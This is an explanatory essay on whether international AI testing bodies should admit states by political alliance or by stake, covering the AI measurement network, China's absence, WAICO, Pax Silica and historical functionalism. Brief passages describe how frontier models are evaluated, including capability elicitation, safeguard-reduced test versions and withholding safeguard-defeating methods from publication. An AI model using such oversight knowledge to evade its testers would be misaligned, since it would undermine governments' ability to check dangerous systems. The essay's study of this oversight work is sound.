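# Who should belong to international AI safety testing bodies: political allies or the states with most at stake?

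## What does membership in an AI safety testing body give a country?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work at a meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is a multilateral testing body, meaning a standing arrangement through which three or more governments develop, run, compare or recognise tests of AI systems. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical office that tests advanced AI. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) names four areas of joint work: research, testing, guidance on reading test results, and the inclusion of other countries.

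China was not among them. TIME called its absence notable, and reported that on the opening day the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a "reasoning" model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1. So a state with developers close to the front of the field was not a member of a body for testing such systems, while Kenya was a member despite having no developer of that kind. Should governments choose their partners in this work by political alliance, or by how much each state has to do with the technology and its dangers? The answer depends partly on what membership gives a country, which depends on what the testers do.

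### How a government tests a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Testers start by choosing a risk to examine, such as whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. *Best Practice* (2026), the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to settle their purpose first, then define the exact ability they mean to measure and check that their tasks measure it. Answering graduate-level biology questions well, for example, does not show that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

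Evaluators then design the test, often starting from a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring scheme. A benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score near the top, and if its questions have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. Evaluators also have to decide how to word the prompts and mark the answers. Under the Network's guidance, they mark all models the same way but can vary the prompts when testing what a model can do at its best, because wording that suits one model may hide another's ability. Drawing out that best performance is called capability elicitation, and if evaluators do it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

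None of this helps without access to the model. Anyone can test a public model through its ordinary interface, but testing a model before release requires the developer's consent or a law that compels access. Some evaluators can only send prompts and read replies, while others can inspect the model's internal workings or retrain a copy. Deeper access allows better measurements but also creates more opportunities to steal or tamper with the model. The American member of the Network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and gets access through agreements with the companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the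 agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The evaluators then run the test, keep records of it, look for faults in their own software and work out what the score means. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute for a series by Network members, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that gets 87 right may therefore be no better.

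Finally, the evaluators decide who sees which results. The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail to fix the fault. It would keep weapons-related question sets and effective methods for defeating safeguards out of public reports.

Governments that try to test AI models jointly run into problems early. For its first joint exercise, the Network tested Llama 3.1 405B, which required no special access because Meta had already released it for download. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work. Even so, small differences in method could affect the results, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

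### Five benefits, which often come apart

The clearest benefit of Network membership is a say over testing methods, which is worth having if small differences in method change results. This say falls short of a vote. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written shortly before the San Francisco meeting, found no formal procedure for making decisions. Members have since worked by consensus. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points they agreed on after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. One is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. A country whose language the big developers neglect would understandably want to take part in those discussions.

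The larger members have used their influence. NIST (2026) reported that the San Diego consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. The July 2026 guidance openly builds on a NIST draft. Because the guidance is public, countries outside the Network can follow it as well as members can, but they have much less chance to shape it.

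Membership does not guarantee pre-deployment access, as a case from 2026 shows unusually clearly. In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model, which it considered exceptionally good at finding security flaws, to a select group of organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it. The European Union, also a member of the Network, had less access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it. The EU's own cybersecurity agency got access to a later version, Mythos 5, in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed it. The agency did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already available by then, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives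 EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported.

Britain did not get Mythos 5.1 either. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release testing, although the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's access changed even though it remained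 a close ally, a founding member of the Network and its coordinator for the year throughout.

In 2024, Adan and colleagues gave three reasons for leaving access to bilateral deals: the material is too sensitive to share among ten governments, the companies want to choose whom they deal with, and the Network has no way to put pressure on them. The American and British governments can apply some pressure, because companies operate in their jurisdictions.

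A country without access to a model might still learn what others found when they tested it. For smaller members, this third benefit, seeing sensitive results, may matter more than access, since reading a finding takes far fewer resources than producing one. But the founding members promised to share results only "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. Software for running tests is fairly safe to share. Sharing elicitation techniques is riskier, because a rival could use them to get more out of its own models, and Adan and colleagues thought that methods for national security tests might best stay among states that already exchange intelligence. Companies may also volunteer fewer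 models if they expect the results to be shared. The Canadian institute does name Network members among the parties who could receive details of how a safeguard fails, so membership makes a government a plausible recipient of sensitive results but does not entitle it to them.

The fourth benefit is recognition of a country's own results. Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's test results. If Japan accepted Singapore's results, a developer that had passed a test in Singapore would not need to repeat it in Japan, and Singapore's institute would gain a good deal of authority. The Network has not set up mutual recognition. Its founding text contains no promise to accept another member's findings, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) has the more modest aim of making evaluations comparable. Recognition probably requires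 comparable evaluations, but governments would still have to agree to rely on each other's work.

Help in building capacity is the last of the five benefits, and the one that depends least on membership. The founding members said they would share information and tools with countries at all levels of development. At the launch, the United States set aside $3.8 million for AI research and capacity in countries that partner with its aid agency, whether or not they belong to the Network. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* sets out staff exchanges and shared computing power arranged between those two countries. Members do get practice in running tests, which teaches an office things it would not learn from reading about them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of three members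 that ran the cybersecurity tests in the Network's third joint exercise.

People who disagree over whether to admit a country may have different benefits of membership in mind. Giving a rival government a say in how to calculate confidence intervals is a small concession compared with giving it a working method for stripping the safeguards from an unreleased model.

### Three admission rules, and a test of competence

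An alignment rule admits states by political alliance or shared political values. ("Alignment" here does not refer to the technical problem of making AI systems pursue human aims.) A stake rule admits states that build AI systems, are exposed to their harms, use the technology or can contribute to the tests. Universal membership is open to every state.

The United States used both kinds of reasoning when it announced the San Francisco meeting in September 2024. In NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appealed to political alignment when she spoke of coordination with "allies and like-minded partners". But ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* also reports her argument that every country ought to agree on some AI risks, which applies to non-allies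 as well. By November the press seems to have settled on the first reading, judging by the headline of O'Brien and Ortutay's *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (2024).

Adan and colleagues observed that no country is immune to dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks. If exposure alone is enough for a seat, every state qualifies under the stake rule. Anyone who wants to use the rule to select members has to say how much stake is enough, or which kind counts most.

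All three rules differ from a test of technical competence, which would admit applicants based on whether they can do the work. A consortium run by NIST comes close to using only this test. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes it as open to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, and it brought together more than 280 organisations. The closest example for states is the top tier of the scheme that Adan and colleagues proposed for the Network, which would give full voting rights to countries with an established institute or an equivalent body.

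A competence test can be added to any of the three rules. Added to an alignment rule, it would keep out an ally with no technical staff. It is closest to the stake rule when a state's claim rests on what it can contribute, but the two still give different answers in some cases, since a country may be badly exposed to AI-enabled fraud and have nobody who can run an evaluation. Competence also differs from political alignment, as China shows. The Shanghai AI Lab, which the Chinese government backs, built a widely used evaluation platform, and a body that selected members only for skill would find it hard to turn away the people who built it.

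### Exclusion, invitation and staying away

A state can be missing from a membership list for several reasons, so its absence does not prove that a rule excluded it. Formal exclusion needs a written criterion that the state fails. The Network had no such criterion when it began; Adan and colleagues described it as closer to a gathering of separate offices than to an organisation in its own right. Membership was by invitation, and hosts can invite selectively without stating a principle. They can also invite a state to only part of a meeting. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain asked Chinese officials to some sessions and kept them out of others. In San Francisco, scientists from governments outside the Network joined the discussions, and the American hosts called the ten members "initial", which left room for more members.

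Some states choose to stay out or take a minor role. An institute needs money and scarce specialists, and a government may reasonably decide to rely on the published guidance, which is free. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement that led to the Network but take part only through the European Union, and few people would call that exclusion. A country's absence is therefore weak evidence that membership depends on political alignment until we know whether it asked to join and what answer it got.

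Asking which membership rule is best combines three questions: which rule produces sound tests that catch dangerous models, which is fair to the people who live with the consequences, and which one governments will actually adopt. A body made up only of allies might test very well and still give no voice to most of the countries that use the models. Universal membership might be the fairest arrangement, but it might also leave the body with no developer willing to entrust it with an unreleased system. The White House's request of September 2026 is relevant to the third question because it showed how far the government with most of the leading developers would go to get access first, even ahead of Britain. The request is not evidence of whether British testing had been making the models safer.

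## Who belongs to the existing bodies, and how were they chosen?

### The Network's ten members

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of May 2024, in which governments at an AI summit in South Korea agreed to develop a global network of AI safety institutes that would work together on technical research. China sent representatives to the summit, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments. But the Chinese government did not join the Seoul Statement, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

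The Network opened in San Francisco six months later. Five of its ten members belong to the G7, and every member except Kenya had signed the Seoul Statement.

The membership has stayed the same since then. Britain became coordinator in December 2025, when the members dropped "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The ten members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and companies and civil society groups joined them. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published a paper on an open problem in testing. The French paper, for example, advises evaluators who are short of money or computing power to work out which decision their results could change, and then to start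 with light tests. UK AISI reported that the members will turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

The Network started without a written criterion for membership, and its announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 do not supply one. They do contain two rather different ideas of what the group is for. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, argued in the December announcement that testing has to be global because companies develop and deploy advanced AI globally. That is an argument from stake, and if it governed admission, it would be hard to stop at ten members. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives an openly political account of American participation, stating that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter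 authoritarian influence". This is one member's reason for taking part. It suggests how Washington would probably respond to a Chinese application, but it is weaker evidence of how the original ten came together.

Kenya is the hardest member to explain. The British announcement describes the members as representing major global economies, which does not fit Kenya well. Kenya's exposure to AI-enabled fraud or cyberattacks gives it no stronger claim to membership than Nigeria or Bangladesh has. Political ties explain its membership slightly better, since the United States had made Kenya a "major non-NATO ally" in June 2024, five months before the San Francisco meeting. Yet Argentina, Brazil, Israel and the Philippines have the same status and are not members. Perhaps the organisers wanted an African country in a group that had promised to include states at all levels of development. None of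 the three later announcements gives a reason.

India is not a member of the Network, although it has an AI safety institute, has joined an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and hosted the February 2026 AI summit where Network members planned to continue their discussions. Either an institute and good relations with Washington are not enough for membership, or India has not asked to join.

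### Why China is not a member

Selection by political alignment would explain China's absence, but there are other possible explanations. DigiChina describes three that observers were discussing in private. China may have been slow to create an institute, because of bureaucratic friction or because it had no precedent for such an office. The organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Or Chinese officials may have worried that they would announce an institute, receive no invitation and look foolish. DigiChina found the back story unclear, but concluded that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

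These explanations can all be true. An official who expected Western governments to turn China away would have had little reason to hurry.

China had already taken part in international talks on AI safety. A vice minister of science and technology led its delegation to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, despite fierce opposition to Chinese participation. China signed the summit's declaration, whose signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Individual Chinese experts later joined some of the San Francisco meetings.

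China launched its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in February 2025, three months after the San Francisco meeting, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a consortium of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. It did not include a separate Beijing institute that already had "AI safety" in its name. The association's website was at first only in English, which suggests it was meant mainly for a foreign audience.

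Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment study. They found that the association's main function was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, though several of its member institutions do run tests. Some of these tests look for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image. Others check whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, which is much closer to what the Network's members do. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the testing is sometimes unclear.

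The association's relationship to the state is also unclear. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. They have said that the government supports them, and Singer and colleagues find this credible. But NIST describes the Network's members as government bodies, and the association may not be one. Its consortium structure would be less of a problem, because Canada, France and India also assembled their institutes from existing organisations.

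The association gives the Network's members a group to contact if they want someone to speak for China in technical discussions. As it stood in mid-2025, it would not satisfy members who want a government office that runs its own evaluations, though the Shanghai AI Laboratory might. China was still outside the Network in July 2026, seventeen months after the association's launch, which makes it harder to attribute its absence only to the lack of an institute. It is unclear whether China ever asked to join.

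### Larger groupings that do not test AI

Several larger groups of countries now cooperate on AI, but none of them is a testing body. Press reports often present these groups as rival camps. They show how the United States and China choose partners when the work does not require technical staff or access to unreleased models.

The most ambitious is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries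 to choose* (2026) reported that nine more countries had signed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight of the nine: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

The agreement still had 38 signatories in November, when China became the first of them to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government has since accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, as the Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reported. The figure of 38 therefore includes countries that have signed the agreement but not ratified it.

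When they signed, Russian officials said WAICO's main functions were to bring technical standards closer together, make AI systems work with one another and encourage open-source development. Testing models is not among the functions listed in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Kazakhstan's summary of the agreement, in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, adds the aim of closing the technology gap between countries and a restriction to civilian AI. Common standards could one day lead to common tests, which would make WAICO a multilateral testing body with several times as many members as the Network.

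The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. ChinaTechNews counts seven founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU, Germany and Greece joined in June. That month, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed seven of the Network's ten members as participants. It did not list Canada, France or Kenya, although France is part of the EU.

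Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, has called it a "coalition of capabilities". Many participants make chips, mine minerals or finance data centres, which is consistent with a stake rule, but the language of trust is at least as prominent. *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (The National, 2026) reported that when the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, its minister Saeed Al Hajeri said membership confirmed his country as a "trusted partner" and gave it access to technology that many countries lack. Qatar had joined two days earlier. Neither country is a democracy, so trust here has to mean something other than shared democratic values. Pax Silica follows an alignment rule based on political alliance, which can admit states that a rule based on political values would keep out.

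Ten Pax Silica participants went further on 15 November 2026, when they signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. They also proposed five working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The one closest to the Network's subject would cover "SI security and resilience" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI). The other four would deal with innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and secure trading hubs.

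The AI Opportunity Statement is a separate and looser American document. Thirty-five countries and regions signed it on 25 June 2026, and a government did not need any benchmarks of its own to sign. The signatories agreed to promote innovation-friendly regulation and mobilise private companies, among other things, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The National quoted Helberg as explaining that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

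In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell these 35 signatories that participation in Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and to urge them to "choose deliberately". These quotations come from Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which also quotes a US official as saying "you can't have it both ways." The draft did not name China or WAICO, but it is hard to think of another initiative that fits that description.

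The only country then known to be in both camps was Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica on 25 June and WAICO three weeks later, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. A letter to 35 governments was a large response to one case, so its main purpose was probably to deter others. The letter was undated, the State Department had not sent it by mid-August, and no later report that it was sent seems to have appeared. So far, it is evidence of what some American officials wanted, not of a rule that any country has had to follow.

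The threatened penalty concerned Pax Silica, and the reported text does not apply it to the Network. But the draft goes beyond an ordinary alignment rule, because it would also have restricted which other organisations friendly states could join.

### The universal case at the United Nations

The United Nations is the clearest example of universal membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, but the panel consists of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

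UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for open membership at WAICO's launch in Shanghai, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He was talking about governing AI in general, and it would take a further argument to show that every nation should also take part in testing unreleased models.

The United States and China both attended the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, but stated opposing positions. The Network has never brought the two governments together. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

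The panel produced a preliminary report the same month. Its summary, available in Russian as the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), assesses empirical evidence on the opportunities and risks of AI, with a commitment to avoid undue optimism or pessimism. Reviewing evidence requires much less access than testing does, because a panel can read a published evaluation without using the model.

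### How one study classified the membership rules

The entry rules described so far come from membership lists and officials' remarks. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) attempted a more systematic comparison in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. In June 2026, a month before WAICO's founding ceremony, they used public documents to code fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions. They recorded the type of entry test each one uses and rated its breadth from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal). They also scored its "formalisation" out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

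The last main measure is what they call normative orientation. For each principle, a coder gives an instrument 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how much emphasis its text places on it. The index is then

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

A body that stresses only rights and safety would score −2, and one that stresses only the other three would score +3. These are the results for the bodies closest to the present question:

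| Body | Entry rule | Breadth | Orientation | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Values-gated | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Values-gated | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability-gated | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Universal-open | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Universal-open | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |

The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that began in 2020, ties its work to human rights and its members' shared democratic values. The Network had the lowest breadth score of the fifteen cases. Among these cases, only WAICO and the earlier Chinese declaration of 2023 combined universal membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance, with WAICO as its first organisation.

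The Network's "values-gated" label is open to some doubt because the Network has published no admission rule. The Global Partnership's founding members, by contrast, wrote their values into its purpose. The Network's members may well have chosen each other partly for political reasons, but the label records that inference as fact, and it does not explain why Kenya is a member and India is not.

The coding also has no category for stake, such as a state's exposure to AI harms or how much it uses AI. The closest category, "capability-gated", applies to one of the fifteen cases, the OECD principles. We therefore can't tell from the study whether stake rules are rare in AI governance or whether the researchers had no category for them.

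I would be careful with one of its broader findings as well.

Guey and colleagues observe that the bodies that screen members by shared values are the ones that lean towards rights and safety. But a founding text that commits members to human rights will tend to produce both the "values-gated" label and a lower orientation score, so the pattern comes partly from how the measures work.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. Their fifteen cases are a small part of the field, since an earlier inventory found more than a hundred institutions. They chose the two axes in advance instead of deriving them from the data. They also compared WAICO's early statements of intent with negotiated legal texts, which are usually more specific. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University, which is also the contact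 address for the Chinese AI safety association. They declare no competing interests, and they have published their scores so that others can dispute them.

Some of the scores are already out of date. WAICO received 1 out of 5 for formalisation when it was only a proposal. It now has a founding agreement, a list of signatories and a secretariat in Shanghai, which would probably raise its score to at least 3, the same as the Network's.

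### Did the predictions about WAICO come true?

Guey and colleagues also made three predictions about WAICO, which can now be given a first check against its signatories. They correctly expected the membership to lean towards developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. Ten African and twelve Asian countries were among the 29 founders, and no G7 or EU country was, as The Business Times' *Waico* noted. The eight later signatories whose names are public fit the same pattern. But the prediction was not very risky, because reports about the regional spread of the invited countries were already circulating when the paper came out.

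They also predicted that the founding arrangements would set no political or values-based condition on entry. Official statements support this. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said when China proposed the body that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the agreement and mentions the purposes of the UN Charter, joint contribution and shared benefits, but no test of a state's political system. The membership article would settle the matter, since it could still give existing members a veto over applicants.

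The remaining prediction was that WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI would have few members in common. Two of the Global Partnership's 29 members, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both, and Senegal would be a third if it is one of WAICO's ten African founders. The overlap is small enough for the prediction to stand, especially as the researchers never said how much would count as "little". But they also expected states to divide into opposing camps, whereas Brazil and Serbia joined a group built on shared democratic values and then joined WAICO, which has no stated requirement that members share them.

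## What counts as a stake in AI safety testing?

Guey and colleagues had no category for stake, and they would have needed more than one. A country can have a stake because it builds AI systems, is exposed to their harms, uses them or can contribute to tests, and each criterion gives a different list of countries.

### Four measures of stake

Hosting frontier development is the easiest stake to observe. A state hosts it if the companies that build the most capable models are based there, and a rough indicator is the number of notable models its organisations release in a year. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's annual AI Index, gives 50 for American companies in 2025 and 30 for Chinese ones. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a summary of the same index, gives China 31, South Korea five, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom one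 each. The United Kingdom's figure looks low given that Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, presumably because the index credits Google's models to the United States. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so a rule that reserved seats for hosts of frontier developers would admit the United States and China and perhaps no other state.

There is a decent argument for such a small group. If most of the danger comes from a few countries, agreement among them may deal with most of it. Adan presents this argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay from before the Bletchley Park summit that goes on to argue for wider inclusion. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues add in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that broad cooperation should not dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and their governments. But a host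 also has an interest in its own companies passing the tests.

Governments could also manipulate the count. They could pay a national company to release lightly modified versions of someone else's model, or persuade a foreign developer to register a subsidiary in their country. A similar dispute has already arisen in shipping, over whether a country "owns" the ships that fly its flag.

Exposure to harm is much harder to measure. One indicator is a country's losses from AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks. Another is how often a model's safeguards fail in the country's main languages, which evaluators can test directly. Who qualifies depends on the harm. Some harms, such as Adan's example of biological weapons designed with freely published AI tools, could reach every country, so every country would qualify. Countries can be ranked by their fraud losses, but using total losses in dollars favours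 rich countries, while using losses relative to income favours poor ones.

Adan offers no national figures for exposure, and they would be difficult to compile, since scam victims often can't tell whether the scammer used AI. A government could therefore relabel ordinary fraud as AI-enabled. A government embarrassed by its losses might instead label AI-enabled fraud as ordinary and lose a seat it needs. The measure also gives countries a reason not to improve their defences, since doing so would weaken their claim to membership.

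Dependence means how far a country relies on AI systems already in use. The best available indicator is probably the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts this share at 17.8% worldwide. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. The United States, which builds most of the leading models, ranks only 21st, with 31.3%. The share is 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap is growing.

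These figures measure use rather than dependence. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a doctor who works with one all day. Microsoft sells AI products and builds its estimates mainly from activity on its own platforms, a limitation that matters most where those platforms are less common. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports a figure of 16.4% for China but notes that consolidated Chinese data was lacking. Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it substitutes the regional average, so a figure for Kenya might contain little information about Kenya. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that this substitution affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

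A dependence rule based on this indicator would favour rich countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method and covered 147 economies, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP. A government could also raise its score quite cheaply by giving citizens free subscriptions or adding a chatbot to its tax-filing website. It also matters whose systems a country depends on. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes growing use of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in Africa, so an African state with a strong claim under this measure might care more about tests of Chinese models than of American ones.

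The last measure is ability to contribute, which covers evaluators, languages, computing power and money. No single indicator captures all of these, but the number of AI researchers is a reasonable start. The United States has more AI talent than any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although the number of researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, according to The Next Web, but a testing body could use only the computing power their owners agreed to provide.

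On this measure, poorer countries have the most to offer in languages. The MMMLU benchmark tests models on the same questions in 14 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Hindi and Bengali. Testing in those languages requires people who can write good questions and recognise dangerous answers.

A state can exaggerate its contribution by pledging money or staff it never delivers. It could also send evaluators who report mainly to its intelligence services. The body can deal with the first problem by counting only what members have already delivered, but this would shut out new applicants, who have not had a chance to deliver anything.

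### Canada's functional principle

The idea that a country's place in an international body should depend on the body's task is much older than AI. In the early twentieth century, writers such as Leonard Woolf and David Mitrany argued that countries which came to depend on each other economically and socially would be less likely to fight. Their theory, functionalism, influenced the founders of the United Nations and its specialised agencies. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Functionalism* explains that Canadians extended the theory to representation, arguing that seats and influence in each UN body should go to countries with a special interest in its subject and something to contribute.

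Canada had good reasons to like this idea. In 1943 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were running the Allied war effort, and Canadian officials feared that they would run the peace too. Full equality between states did not appeal to the officials either, because it would have given Canada no more say than the smallest member. That July, Mackenzie King's government publicly set out its "functional principle". As the Canadian magazine Policy Options describes it, a state's role in a decision should reflect how strong its interest in the matter was and how much it could contribute.

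The ranking of states could then change from one subject to another. Canada was not a great military power, but it grew a lot of wheat. Hume Wrong, the diplomat who developed the principle, argued that Canada should be treated as a great power wherever it had a great power's resources. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Humphrey Hume Wrong* lists these resources as food, minerals and air power.

Other governments could also define a stake in ways that favor themselves. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, delegates argued over who should get seats on the UN Security Council beyond the five permanent members, and several governments proposed criteria that would have helped their own case. The Netherlands wanted permanent seats for middle powers. India proposed combining population and economic capacity. Several Latin American states wanted regional distribution, and Canada wanted preference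 for countries willing and able to contribute.

The compromise, Article 23 of the UN Charter, requires the General Assembly to consider first a country's contribution to peace and security and the UN's other purposes, and also fair geographic distribution. According to Policy Options, geography has mattered more in practice. A stake rule written into a founding document could have the same problem, because the members who later apply it can give most weight to whichever part suits them.

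Canadian statements of the principle also changed in emphasis. King told his parliament in March 1945 that a state's position should match the functions it could perform, according to a newspaper report headed *World Security*. This version drops a country's interest in the matter and leaves only its ability to contribute. Adam Chapnick, in a chapter of Donaghy and Carroll's *In the National Interest*, likewise defines the principle by a state's capacity and willingness to contribute. He notes that great powers would take part in every decision regardless, and that smaller states had the best chance of influencing the issues the great powers cared about least.

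This last point is discouraging for smaller states that want a say in AI testing. The United States and China both treat frontier AI as a matter of national power, so by Chapnick's logic a functional claim would carry less weight there than on almost any other subject.

*International functionalism and democracy* reports criticism that Mitrany's functionalism was apolitical and technocratic, and that it underestimated how strongly governments and the public would resist handing power to international experts. The events of 1945 support part of this criticism. Governments have to choose the formula for measuring stakes, however technical it looks, and they can usually work out in advance who will benefit.

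### The all-affected principle

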